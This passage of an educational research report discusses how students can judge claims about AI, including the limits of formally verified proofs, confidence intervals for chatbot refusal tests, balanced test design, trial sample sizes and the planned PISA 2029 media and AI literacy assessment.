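| Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong results from a program that finishes normally |
| A model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip | Other chips, and any differences between the model and a real computer |
| The versions that Claude worked on, some of them after it had fixed bugs | Older versions that people still use |

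The type of chip is a bigger limit than it may seem, because most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 design is harder to model but much more widely used. The announcement came eight days after Anthropic's and describes a proof about a complete program on an x86 chip. A student who had learned that AI can't do this for ordinary computers would have had to revise that belief within about a week.

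Anthropic sells Claude, so it gains if people are impressed. But a separate program checks every step of Claude's proof and rejects any that doesn't follow, no matter who wrote it. Readers therefore don't have to take the company's word for the logic, though they still have to ask whether the statement Claude proved is the one they care about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made this point about an earlier Claude project in *The proof is in the spec*, noting that a checked proof covers only its own model of the software and its own definition of correct behaviour.

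Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification and so has a reason to say that experts are still necessary. So it helps that Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees despite being very optimistic about the method. Keles writes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Smith counts 180 million lines of proofs and Keles mentions a billion, but the project's size doesn't help students judge what the proofs establish.

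A credulous student may decide that an app is unhackable because it uses one of the 123 libraries. She may also conclude that Claude itself is safe, but the proofs are about other people's software, and a system that writes flawless proofs could still give dangerous medical advice. An overly skeptical student may assume a chatbot's proofs are worthless because chatbots make things up, overlooking the checker that tests the proofs.

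Both mistakes are common among adults. Tolmach and Klaus describe the replies to a post in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that formal methods had helped him fix bugs. Some readers thought that anyone could now verify software with a single prompt, while others dismissed the effort as play-acting.

### Safety claims without a proof

Companies usually support safety claims with test results, not proofs. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot refused all 200 dangerous requests that its staff tried. That is evidence of safety, but it is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. (When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of tries gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.) If users made 100,000 such requests a month, as many as 1,500 could succeed. The rate could be higher if users disguise their requests and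 the company's staff did not.

A critic might post a screenshot of the same chatbot answering a dangerous request. This shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. If the previous version answered 60 of the 200 requests, the new one is still a big improvement. A student would be as wrong to call its safeguards useless because of one screenshot as to call them perfect because of one test.

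Predictions are harder to judge because nobody can look up the answer yet. Students can still assess the evidence and reasoning behind a prediction. They can also turn a vague prediction into one they can check, such as "By next June, a chatbot will pass our school's final physics exam", and each write down a probability. In June the teacher can score those probabilities with the Brier rule described earlier. A prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years would take too long to score, so a teacher should ask students how good the reasons for it are and not mark them on whether they agree.

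### How to test the lesson

A test of this lesson must not reward students for being generally enthusiastic or gloomy about AI. One solution is to use 24 claims, with equal numbers of each type.

| Type of claim | Well supported | Poorly supported |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do something | 3 | 3 |
| AI can't do something | 3 | 3 |
| AI is safe in some respect | 3 | 3 |
| AI is dangerous in some respect | 3 | 3 |

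A student who accepts every claim gets 12 right, as does one who rejects every claim, accepts only the praise for AI, or accepts only the criticism. To do better, students have to look at the evidence. The poorly supported claims in the first row overstate what AI can do, and those in the second understate it. Teachers worried about AI might easily leave out the second kind when writing a test.

Students would rate how likely each claim is to be well supported, from 0 to 100%, instead of ticking "yes" or "no". Researchers could then measure calibration and the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't change if students only become more doubtful of everything. Half the claims should be on topics the lessons never mentioned. If the lessons dealt with chatbots and coding, the test could include driverless cars and medical scans.

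Each answer on a test of claims about AI needs a date, because the correct answer can change within a school year. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how many freelance projects AI systems complete at least as well as a paid professional. The best system managed 2.5% at the launch of the index and 16.1% eight months later, The Decoder reports. The claim "AI can do fewer than one in 20 of these projects to a professional standard" was therefore well supported at launch but false eight months later. A test could ask what the evidence supported on a particular date, such as 1 March 2027, and give all students the same saved web pages from that day. Saved pages keep the answers stable, but they make searching easier than it is on the open web, so researchers should add a few claims that students have to investigate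 online.

Before the trial starts, a group of people who did not design the lesson, including both admirers and critics of AI, should write the answer key. They need to agree on how well the evidence supports each claim, but not on how dangerous AI will become. If they disagree about the evidence for a claim, they can drop it.

Students should take a second test, with new claims, about four months later. Half the classes would take version A first and version B later, and the other half would take them in the opposite order. Otherwise, if the second version were easier, higher scores could look like lasting learning.

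### How many classes a trial would need

An effect of 0.2 SD would be a realistic target, a little below what the Bihar course achieved four months after it ended. If students' scores have an SD of three claims, 0.2 SD means 0.6 more correct verdicts out of 24. Researchers would need about 785 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, if they could assign each student separately.

They would have to assign whole classes, however, which multiplies the sample they need by a number called the design effect:

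design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of students tested per class, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4. The trial then needs about 2,670 students, or 107 classes. If researchers ignored the design effect and tested 785 students in whole classes, they would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the lesson's effect, and schools might wrongly conclude that the lesson had failed.

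Some students will miss the second test, as about a quarter did in the African secondary schools. With 19 students left per class, the design effect falls to 2.8 and the trial needs 116 classes instead of 107. Absences therefore reduce precision only slightly, though they could still bias the comparison.

A sensible trial might therefore recruit 130 classes, which allows for up to 14 dropping out, and take only one from each school so that the lessons can't spread to a comparison class in the same school. Half the classes, chosen at random, would get four one-hour lessons over three months. The other half would spend four hours on something equally new, such as making a podcast. Testing students before the course could save a lot of money. If earlier scores explained half of the variation in later ones, both within and between classes, the trial would need only about half as many classes.

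### What PISA 2029 will measure

The OECD's planned assessment will be far larger than any such trial. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run it, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. But the assessment has a different purpose, and only part of it is about judging claims.

In the first draft of the plan, Vargas-Madriz and colleagues divide media and AI literacy into five competences. They recommend giving a quarter of the test time to analysing and evaluating content and a quarter to creating it. The other half would go to using digital tools, taking part and working with others online, and acting responsibly.

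In the draft's longest example, the student plays a journalist whose manager wants to know whether a news item is true. The student searches a simulated web, opens pages in new tabs, and reports whether the item is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links to the evidence. This is lateral reading, and the test would record it directly instead of relying on students' accounts of what they do. In shorter tasks, students might decide whether a picture is an advertisement or AI-made and explain why, or say in which situations they would use a chatbot. Other tasks may ask them to tell accurate chatbot answers from wrong ones.

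None of the example tasks has students judge a claim about what AI can do or how safe it is. But the draft says students should recognise AI's capabilities and limitations when they use it for learning, so the final test could still include such a task. The OECD will revise the plan after trying it out.

The draft also calls for "a healthy dose of skepticism". The test could measure either good judgment or suspicion, depending on how many of its news items and chatbot answers are accurate and whether students earn as much credit for accepting accurate ones as for rejecting inaccurate ones. One proposed task does let students answer that information is safe to accept.

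PISA can't show which lessons work, because it doesn't assign students to lessons. Students will report in questionnaires how much they have learned about media and AI at school, but schools that teach more about these subjects may differ in other ways. The results will still be useful to anyone planning a trial, because they should show what untaught 15-year-olds find difficult and how much scores differ between schools.

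The OECD plans to publish the full results of PISA 2025's special subject, learning in the digital world, in May 2027 (OECD, 2026). On a similar timetable, the results of the PISA 2029 media and AI test would appear in 2031, when the chatbots that students judged in the test would be at least two years old.
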